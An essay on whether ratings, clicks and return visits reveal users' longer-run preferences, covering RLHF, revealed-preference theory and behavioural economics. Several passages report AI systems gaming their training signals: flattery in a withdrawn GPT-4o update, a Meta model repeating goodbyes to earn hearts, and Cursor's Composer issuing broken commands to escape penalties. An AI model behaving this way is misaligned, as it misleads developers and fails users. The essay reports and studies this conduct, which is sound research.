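# Whether users' ratings of AI suggestions reveal their longer-run preferences

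## How ratings, clicks and return visits are collected and used in training

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train and evaluate them partly on what users do. Users may press a thumbs-up, accept a suggestion, rephrase a request, or return the next day. A feedback signal is any such action that a developer records as evidence about a response.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write to a friend she has not spoken to for three years. The draft explains her side well and goes through what the friend did wrong. She likes it, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. Two days later she rereads it and wishes she had sent two friendly lines instead. The positive rating is probably all the developer will ever record about that draft.

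Her rating was sincere and captured her momentary preference, which is what she favoured during the interaction, before anyone knew the consequences. Her longer-run preference is what she would favour later, with better information or after thinking it over. When do signals like her thumbs-up also show what users would still want after living with the results?

### What developers record, and when

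Users give explicit feedback when they rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick the better of two answers. Developers infer implicit feedback from what users do for other reasons, much as economists infer a "revealed preference" from what people buy.

| Signal | What the developer records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | A verdict on one response | Usually soon after the user reads it |
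| Side-by-side choice | Which of two responses the user picks | Usually before the user has acted on either |
| Accepted or rejected code suggestion | Whether the programmer inserts the proposed code | Within seconds, usually before the code runs |
| Rephrasing or correction | A message that repeats, amends or disputes the request | The next turn of the conversation |
| Conversation length | Number of messages or minutes | When the conversation stops |
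| Return visit | Whether the same person uses the service again | A day to some weeks later |

Of the three signals, only return visits provide information from well after the conversation. They are also the hardest to interpret, because they aren't tied to a particular response. The woman with the estranged friend may come back because she liked the draft or because she needs help with an apology.

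In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta examined whether people's ratings on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot were correlated with being active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for several factors, including how many prompts each person sent on the first day. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations are modest, and people who enjoy a product tend both to press hearts and to return to it. Even a strong correlation would only have linked ratings to later use, not to a later judgement that the advice was good.

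Much of the feedback used in training comes from paid raters, called annotators, rather than from users. These raters compare responses under written guidelines. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that project managers or clients often decide which values the raters apply. Han and colleagues use heart reactions instead because, they argue, annotators' judgements may not match what everyday users care about. Users know what they wanted the answer for, but they follow no guidelines and may not check facts. Paid raters don't risk losing a friend if a suggested message goes badly. Both groups normally rate the message before it is sent.

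### From a choice to a change in behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such data to train a new version of its assistant. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts and the company scores them with several reward signals. The model is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

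Where the scores derive from human judgements, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot score every response that a model writes during training, so developers first train a second model to predict human verdicts. This is the preference model, also called a reward model. In the usual set-up it learns from comparisons. Raters see two responses to one prompt and choose; the preference model gives each response a number, r; and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two numbers into a probability that a rater will choose A over B:

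P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the preference model scores the woman's long, accusing draft at 2 and a short, friendly one at 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the formula gives the long draft a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, of being chosen. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long draft and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over many comparisons.

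So the score predicts which draft raters would choose under the conditions in which they rated. If they chose before any friend had replied, the formula doesn't correct for that. The score also doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within each person. A gap of 1 could mean that 73% of people firmly want the long draft and 27% firmly want the short one, or that everybody wavers and chooses the long draft about 73% of the time.

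Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs offline tests, has its own experts try the model, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings can therefore be used both to train a model and to test whether the training worked. Both happened with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

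The Meta experiment used hearts, which users of Meta AI can leave on a message by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart. Each example recorded whether a single response got a heart, rather than which of two responses a user preferred. The researchers then combined the model's predictions with helpfulness and safety scores based on paid raters' comparisons. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that put most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

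The model also began saying goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model repeated its goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's messages gave no clear instruction. Presumably few users had left a heart because they wanted the assistant to say goodbye. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training produces more of a feature that goes with the reward, whether or not that feature was why people were pleased.

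Human judgments are only part of the reward in current training. OpenAI lists whether users like the answers along with correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, but its account does not give the weight of each. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares responses against written principles, and those comparisons are used to train the preference model.

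### Acceptance as reward at Cursor

In code completion, a user's behaviour can serve directly as the reward, with no preference model in between. The code editor Cursor has a Tab model that guesses the programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on what programmers accept and reject.

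A bad suggestion is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In the company's illustration an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion brings on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing pays 0.15; at 10% it loses 0.15, and silence is better. In general, with a gain of a for acceptance and a loss of b for rejection, the break-even point is b / (a + b). A company that thought interruptions worse could set both at 0.5 and get a threshold of 50%. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, but the principle is the same. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes,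 programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

That looks like an improvement, and most programmers would probably still think so a month later. But the threshold is based on how useful a good guess is and how annoying a bad one is at the moment of typing. If a programmer accepts a line with a subtle bug, the model receives the 0.75 reward, and that doesn't change when the bug turns up weeks later. Rejection is also measured roughly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still thinking about it.

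Cursor has since moved to feedback that arrives somewhat later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, the company's model for larger coding tasks. The A/B test tracked whether an edit stays in the codebase (up 2.28%) and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%). An edit that stays is better evidence of what the user wants than a keypress, but Composer still usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting the edit.

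Reward hacking also occurred here. The training pipeline at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, without being penalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that real users, unlike a benchmark, are unforgiving when a model cheats. That is plausible for code that does not run, but it helps less with a letter that pleases the person who asked for it, because she has no reason to complain until later.

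### Who gives feedback

Every programmer who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't, whereas thumbs and hearts come only from users who choose to give them. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant gets something wrong. The eleven experienced users often asked again in similar words, started a new chat, tried a rival product or finished the job themselves. The other five, including school teachers and retired people, had little practice with complex tasks, and most had not known they could give feedback.

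The study identifies four barriers. The assistant loses track of the goal and the user gives up on it (common ground). The user cannot easily check a claim, so they don't (verifiability). The user knows that something is wrong but cannot put it into words (communication). The user says too little to be useful, such as "try again" (informativeness). Verifiability matters most for interpreting ratings, because a user who has not checked an answer can only rate the impression it made.

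Some of this is due to the interface. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do writing tasks both in ChatGPT and in a version with added tools, which let them comment on individual passages and had the model ask clarifying questions. With the tools, the share of feedback messages tied to the user's goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that said concretely what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. The participants were volunteers recruited through technology companies and universities.

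Missing ratings can mislead a developer when users with a particular taste are more inclined to rate, but matter little when raters differ from other users only in diligence. In an invented example, a thousand users see an agreeable answer and a candid one side by side, and may skip the choice. Of these users, 700 prefer the candid answer and 300 the agreeable one, but only 4% of the first group vote, compared with 20% of the second. The developer receives 60 votes for the agreeable answer and 28 for the candid one, and concludes that 68% of users prefer the agreeable answer when 70% prefer the candid one. A preference model fitted to these votes would score the agreeable answer 0.76 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/28), whereas votes from everyone would have put it 0.85 points lower. With ten million users and the same voting rates, the estimate would be more precise but equally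 wrong. The reversal happens whenever the ratio of the voting rates (here 5 to 1) exceeds the ratio of the group sizes (here 7 to 3).

How often this happens is unclear. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, so the people who give them, and the moments when they do, are clearly not a random sample. But neither their study nor the interviews measured what users who gave no feedback would have chosen.

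### Feedback in chat logs

Developers can get around users' reluctance to press rating buttons by extracting feedback from the conversation itself. Estimates of how common this feedback is vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4% contained feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, counted rephrasings and requests for missing detail as feedback, and found it in more than half of users' later messages. Two thirds of their conversations came from an earlier collection in which annotators had already marked feedback, so that figure is on the high side.

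Nearly all of the feedback was negative. In one of the two collections, many of the praised exchanges were "jailbreaks", in which users coax a model past its safety rules and praise it when it complies. A developer who rewarded every praised response would therefore reward the model for breaking its safety rules. Automatic detection of feedback was also weak. With the study's improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

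Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that had drawn complaints, both with and without seeing the complaints, and trained smaller models on the results. One of these models, trained on rewrites of responses from the WildChat logs, scored higher on a test of short questions when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints (6.86 versus 6.38), but lower on a test of longer, more detailed questions (23.4 versus 28.0). Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because detailed requests already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes strays from those requests.

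In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied to the earlier studies in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to repair them. Feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. A stronger model then judged the repairs. When the large model fixed an error only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed version in just 55% of cases. The figure was 34% for complaints from real conversations, but the automatic check for whether those problems were fixed agreed poorly with human annotators, so the planted errors are the better evidence. If the result holds up, some of the noise found in earlier studies came from the AI judges, and a developer who replaces users with such judges loses corrections that only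 users could supply.

These repairs fix faults that a user noticed immediately, but many complaints are not about faults. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, which is good evidence of what that user wants but a poor reason to change the recipe for everyone else.

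## The argument that choices reveal preferences

Since 1938, economists have argued over what people's choices show about them. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Paul Samuelson set out that year to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. He wanted to work only with what people buy. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when she could have had another for less money, she reveals that she prefers the one she took. Developers who train an assistant on thumbs-up ratings and accepted suggestions infer users' preferences among responses in much the same way.

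### What consistent choices prove

Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper spends £9 on one apple and four loaves. Four apples and one loaf would have cost her only £6, so she seems to prefer the basket with more bread. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £9 on four apples and one loaf, although one apple and four loaves would have cost £6. Nobody who wants more food rather than less, and who ranks baskets in a fixed order, would make both purchases.

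The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, as well as longer loops in which a shopper's purchases put A above B, B above C and C above A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. Under that function, each basket the shopper bought gives her at least as much utility as any other she could have afforded. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes GARP as the only consequence of maximizing utility. Purchases that satisfy GARP therefore can't rule out that the shopper was maximizing utility.

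Several rankings may fit the same finite set of purchases, as Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes. Inferring preferences from purchases also requires some restriction, such as the assumption that more is better. Without one, Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any purchases are compatible with a shopper who doesn't care what she gets. Ratings of an assistant's answers come without prices or quantities, so a developer can't rely on the assumption that more is better.

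Even perfect consistency is little evidence that a user's choices were good. A user who always picks the longer of two answers is consistent, and a utility function based on word count explains all her choices. A user who always picks the more flattering answer is just as consistent.

Real people are often inconsistent too. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) describes gambling studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which participants chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. A developer might run into the same problem if users prefer one version of an assistant when comparing answers side by side, but rate the other version higher when they see one answer at a time.

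### Habit, duty and belief

Beck separates two claims that are often called revealed preference. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the second is that preferences simply are patterns in choices. On the second view, ratings reveal preferences by definition, because "users prefer the flattering answer" just means that they pick it. That is fine for predicting what users will pick next, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the answer benefited them.

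Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977) that people choose for many reasons besides expecting to be better off. Someone may buy the usual newspaper out of habit, or keep a promise out of duty even though they expect to lose by it. In an example he used later, a guest who would like an apple takes one if there are two in the bowl, but politely takes nothing if only one is left. Her choices alone would suggest that she prefers an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. An observer has to know about her manners to see that she is being sensible.

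Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict her later choices badly. A user makes the same kind of mistake when she gives a thumbs-up to an answer containing an invented fact. She wanted a true answer and thought she had one, but she rewarded an invented fact.

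Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to people's actual interests. Most of their evidence comes from saving and investment:

- **Passive choice.** People tend to accept whatever happens if they do nothing. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically, 86% to 96% were in it.
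- **Complexity.** People put off hard decisions. Every ten extra funds on a plan's menu went with a fall in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points.
- **Limited personal experience.** New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee they become less likely to pay it again the next month.
- **Third-party marketing.** Some index funds charge around ten times as much as others for tracking the same shares, and investors still buy them, partly because of branding.
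- **Choices over time.** People give extra weight to whatever happens immediately.

Beshears and colleagues illustrate the last condition with an investment, but their numbers also fit a user who wants comments on a job application. Blunt criticism is worth −4 to her when she reads it and 6 later, and she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. A week ahead, both effects are in the future, so she gets −2 + 3 = 1 and wants the criticism. When it is on the screen, she counts the hurt in full, gets −4 + 3 = −1, and would rather have praise. A thumbs-up records only the choice she makes while reading, and her two opposite choices don't show by themselves which one represents her interests.

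### Five premises

A developer who takes high ratings as a sign that suggestions serve users' own longer-run preferences needs five premises:

1. The users who rate stand for the users who do not.
2. A rating judges the suggestion's worth, and not how it flatters the user.
3. The user foresees the consequences of following the suggestion.
4. What the user values now is what she will value over time.
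5. The assistant has not itself produced the standard by which she judges it.

The conclusion follows if all five assumptions are true, but not from any four of them alone. The assumptions are that the raters are typical, that they judge the suggestion itself, that they consider its consequences, that they judge it by their own values, and that they will keep those values.

Even if every rating accurately reflects the rater's preferences, the total can misrepresent users as a whole when raters aren't typical. For example, if users who like agreeable answers vote five times as often as users who like candid ones, the total will overstate how many users prefer agreeable answers.

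The other premises may fail for the woman who wants to write to her estranged friend, even if everybody rates, she knows how the friend will take the letter, and she will care about the friendship as much next year as she does tonight. She may press thumbs-up on the draft because it says she behaved well. She would then be thanking the assistant for a compliment, and she may never send the letter.

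If instead she judges the draft only as a way of getting her friend back, she can be wrong about how the friend will react. Even if she correctly predicts how much the letter will hurt, she may want to hurt her friend tonight and want the friendship back in a month.

The assistant's influence on her standards is harder to detect. Over several weeks of conversation, it may have given her the idea that friends should settle their grievances before they make up. She likes the draft by that standard, even though she foresees the quarrel it will cause, and she still approves of it a year later. Her later verdict agrees with her rating, but the assistant influenced both. A developer who compared ratings with later satisfaction would identify users who had misjudged the consequences, but would see no problem in her case. Whether her later approval should still count depends on what we mean by a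 longer-run preference.

For some tasks the premises are close to true. A programmer who accepts a suggested completion of a variable name sees the whole suggestion at once, has no reason to be swayed by vanity, and will want the same name tomorrow. The premises are far from true for advice on whether to leave a husband. Most uses fall in between, and for these the argument can work even if the premises don't hold exactly, as long as users' mistakes cancel out.

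### Feedback as a noisy choice

Machine learning researchers don't usually assume that people always choose what is best for them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat feedback as a choice that is only roughly right. Their examples are about robots, but the mathematics is the same for assistants. A person picks one option, c, from a set of options, and the probability that she picks it rises with its reward, r, which measures how well it serves what she wants:

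P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β·r) over all the options)

β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and she picks an option that scores one point higher than the other 73% of the time. With the same one-point difference, she picks the higher-scoring option 95% of the time at β = 3 and only 55% at β = 0.2.

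To use the formula, a developer has to work out what the person was choosing between. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so switching it off shows that she prefers a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. The alternatives are less obvious when someone praises a robot. Studies have found that people reward or punish a robot according to how it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat praise as a choice of the robot's behaviour over the expected behaviour. If the same method is applied to an assistant, with β = 1, a user who expected an answer worth 0 has a 73% chance of giving a thumbs-up to an answer worth 1. Once she expects answers worth 2, the chance that she gives the same answer a thumbs-up falls to 27%. A falling share of thumbs-up may therefore mean only that users have got used to good answers.

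Random mistakes matter little when there are many raters. Suppose the short, friendly letter is better by 1 for everyone who wants to write to an estranged friend, and β = 1. Then 73% of raters choose it and the rest choose the worse letter by mistake. With 100 raters, the share a developer observes will be within four or five percentage points of 73% about two-thirds of the time, and with 10,000 raters it will be within half a point about as often.

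Now suppose the long letter gains 2 points with every rater because it tells her that she was right. This moves it from 1 point behind to 1 point ahead, so 73% of raters choose it. With ten thousand ratings, the developer will estimate the gap very precisely but still rank the letters wrongly. The gap that a preference model learns is the true gap plus the bias, and more ratings of the same kind can't separate the two. The bias cancels out if it helps both letters equally, and if it is smaller than the true gap, it distorts the scores but leaves the better letter ranked first.

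Beshears and colleagues draw the same distinction for savers. If people's errors average out to about zero, the average choice is evidence of what typically suits them, although it doesn't show how much they differ. Many American workers hold a lot of their employer's shares in their retirement plans, and in surveys workers on average rated such shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Errors like that mostly go in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove them.

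The noisy-choice formula allows only for random mistakes. Whenever β is above zero, the better of two options gets more than half the votes, so a developer who fits the formula to votes assumes that the majority is right. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot has the wrong model of the person, it may learn a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

### An impulsive part and a forward-looking part

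Impulse also causes mistakes that all go in the same direction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, since the guest would probably not have eaten that on impulse.

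Their mathematical model is about people scrolling through posts or videos on a platform. The platform in it means well. It wants its users to be happy, and it judges this by how long they stay. Each user has two parts. The impulsive part reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking part decides whether to leave. The forward-looking part also decides whether to visit at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only its satisfaction as the user's utility. The result depends on four numbers:

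- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking part is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive part want another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two stages. The user's real interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them gains her v − W. Then she would like to leave, but she stays as long as the impulsive part keeps wanting another item. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each one costs her W. So:

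expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. Here are some invented cases with W = 1:

| Content | v | q | p | Length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
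| Slower to get to the point | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Making the content more moreish adds three unwanted items to the user's visit, and her utility falls from 5 to 2. Making it interesting for longer also adds three items, but she enjoys them and her utility rises from 5 to 8. The visit grows from 5 items to 8 in both cases, so a platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two changes.

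Suppose the platform responds by making the content even more moreish. When p reaches 5/6, visits average ten items and give the user zero utility. Beyond that point she stops coming, so the platform sees usage climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with a utility of exactly zero.

But moreish content may also be better content. If v rises with p, for example as v = 2 + 0.8p, then as p goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, utility rises from 5 to 6 and falls back to 5, while visits lengthen from 5 items to 6 to 8. The platform is therefore right to use visit length as a guide until p reaches 0.5, and wrong to do so after that.

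In the last row of the table, the impulsive part plays no role. The user stays for ten items because she needs all ten, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant does something similar when it takes ten messages to settle what it could have settled in five. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the content that maximizes time differs from the content that maximizes utility, the time-maximizing content is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer with less value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing time is nearly as good as maximizing utility. They suggest that a small survey could help a platform find out which situation it is in.

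Kleinberg and colleagues do not test their model on real users. It also fits assistants less well than video feeds, because people often leave an assistant as soon as they have what they came for. The model assumes that using the platform doesn't change the user, so it can't represent an assistant that alters her standards. It also assumes that her forward-looking part holds her real preferences, but a person who has spent a happy evening watching silly videos might not agree that the part of her that wanted to go to bed was the real one.

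### The case for trusting choices

Defenders of revealed preference distrust what people say about themselves because people give up nothing by saying it. At one company, two thirds of the employees in a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none of them did. Beshears and colleagues think inertia kept these employees from doing what they wanted. The survey fits that explanation, but it also fits one a defender could give, which is that people like to sound prudent and that how much they save is better evidence of what they want.

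Behaviour is harder to fake when people have to give something up or live with the result. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit has to work with it afterwards, and a user who returns to an assistant spends time on it. But a thumbs-up requires almost nothing of the user, and in that respect it is more like a survey answer than a purchase. This defence therefore supports kept edits and return visits much better than thumbs-up ratings, though return visits are still open to the problem with the potato chips.

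Another argument is that choices let economists avoid taking sides on how the mind works. Hédoin reports in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that Samuelson's present-day followers consider Sen's objections harmless. Beck replies that economists can be just as neutral while treating preferences as states of mind, as long as they define those states by their causes and effects and leave the details to psychologists. I think Beck is right about this, but it matters little for a developer, since the five premises are needed whichever theory of the mind is true.

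The worry about paternalism is more serious. A developer that discounts some of the woman's choices has to decide which ones, but it can't observe her interests directly and has its own money at stake. Evidence of widespread bias makes this harder, because it becomes unclear what people would choose without their biases. *Be Happy*, a paper on behavioural public policy, discusses this objection and also the complaint that steering people deprives them of the chance to learn about their own weaknesses. Dieters who know theirs, for instance, avoid the confectionery aisle and keep no ice cream in the house.

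Although Beshears and colleagues present evidence that choices can fail to reveal preferences, they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation". They also think that few situations force anyone to pick between the two. A doctor, for example, can advise a patient who remains free to ignore the advice. They would have governments give such advice only where several different measures of people's interests agree, and otherwise not intervene. An assistant could likewise write the letter the woman asked for and mention that her friend may read the second paragraph as an attack. She might send it anyway, and she might be right to, since she knows what the friend did.

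## What "longer-run preference" can mean

When critics say that a user doesn't really want what an assistant gave her, they could mean several things. Three invented users help illustrate the differences.

A student has a statistics assignment due at midnight. She took the course because she wants to be able to analyse data herself, but tonight she wants the answer, and the assistant gives her a full solution. A month later she can't do a similar problem in the exam, though she passes the course.

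A man wants to end a two-year relationship and dreads the conversation. The assistant writes him a graceful message, and he sends it word for word. His girlfriend guesses that he didn't write it and feels insulted, but she replies kindly and he never finds out.

A widow talks to an assistant for an hour every night, and it comforts her. Her sister would gladly come round in the evenings, but the widow thinks she would be a burden and doesn't ask.

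The student and the man press thumbs-up, and the widow comes back every evening, so the developer records three satisfied users.

### Five meanings

A user's *later preference* is what she would choose at some later date if she faced the same request again. Her choice depends on the date. In exam week, the student would choose hints over a full solution. Five years later, in a job that involves no statistics, she may be glad that the full solution gave her the evening off.

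Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. But if the student knew all the facts, including all of statistics, she would not want to learn statistics, so what she would want then is a bad guide to what she should do tonight. Philosophers call this problem the conditional fallacy, in which imagining a person better informed changes the preference in question.

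*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed his version, proposed in *Moral Realism* (1986), to avoid this problem. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his practical reasoning. Railton asks what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The student's A+ has nothing left to learn about statistics, but she can still want the student to work through the statistics problem.

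A *hindsight judgement* is how the user rates the outcome after living with it. It can differ from her later preference because outcomes depend partly on luck. Because the student passed, she may say the full solution did no harm, but still ask for hints on the next assignment. She also judges only the response she got, since she never finds out how hints would have worked out.

A *reflective preference* is a desire that the user endorses after thinking about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on. The man with the breakup message resembles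 the unwilling addict, because he wants to avoid the conversation and wishes he weren't someone who avoids such conversations. He needs no extra facts to see this, and he could say so just before pressing send.

*Welfare* is what makes the user's life go better, whatever she prefers. Philosophers also call it prudential value. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins, 2019) describes it as what is at stake when something is non-morally good for a particular person. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count, while others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Railton defines a person's good by what A+ would want for him, which ties welfare closely to informed preference. But people also care about things other than their own good. If the man knew everything, he might break up face to face for his girlfriend's sake, even though it would make his own evening worse. Welfare isn't strictly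 a preference, though people often have it in mind when they talk about what users "really" want.

| | Student: full solution or hints? | Man: ready-made message or his own words? | Widow: every night or less often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later preference | Hints in exam week, perhaps the solution five years on | Ready-made message, since he would do the same again | Every night |
| Informed preference | Hints | His own words, since his girlfriend will guess | Less often, since her sister would come |
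| Hindsight judgement | Full solution, since she passed | Ready-made message, since the reply was kind | Every night, since it comforted her |
| Reflective preference | Hints, since she took the course to learn | His own words, since he dislikes avoiding people | Every night, since she has no wish to want it less |
| Welfare | Hints, if knowledge is good in itself | Ready-made message if only his pleasure counts, his own words if honesty does too | Depends on what the conversations replace |

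A developer could learn most of what matters about the student by asking her one good question about why she took the course. Questions help much less with the widow. If the developer asks her in six months, she might say that she still wants the conversations, that they have gone well, and that she is happy to want them. All three answers would rest on the same false belief about her sister, so they would not independently confirm one another.

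### What people remember

Hindsight judgements also depend on memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

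Experienced utility can mean either instant utility, which is how a person feels at a given moment, or remembered utility, which is how she rates the whole episode afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues measure how good an episode really was by its total utility, the sum of its instant utility over time. By this measure, an extra minute of pain always makes an episode worse, and when the pain comes makes no difference.

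People's memories don't follow this rule. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students do two trials. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then left it there for 30 more while the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt. Half the students did the long trial first. The researchers then said there would be a third trial and let each student choose which of the two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a repeat of the experiment.

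The choice makes sense if people judge an episode by the average of its worst and last moments and mostly ignore its length. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. For 21 of the students, pain fell noticeably as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the short trial scores 8.5 under the rule and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, so the long trial seems milder. Yet the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds of pain, which averaged about 6.45 if it fell steadily. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

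Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't base their choice on it. The researchers call that choice a mistake, because they doubt any student would have kept his hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a towel. So in this experiment people's later preference followed their hindsight judgement, and both went against their welfare, at least as far as pain was concerned.

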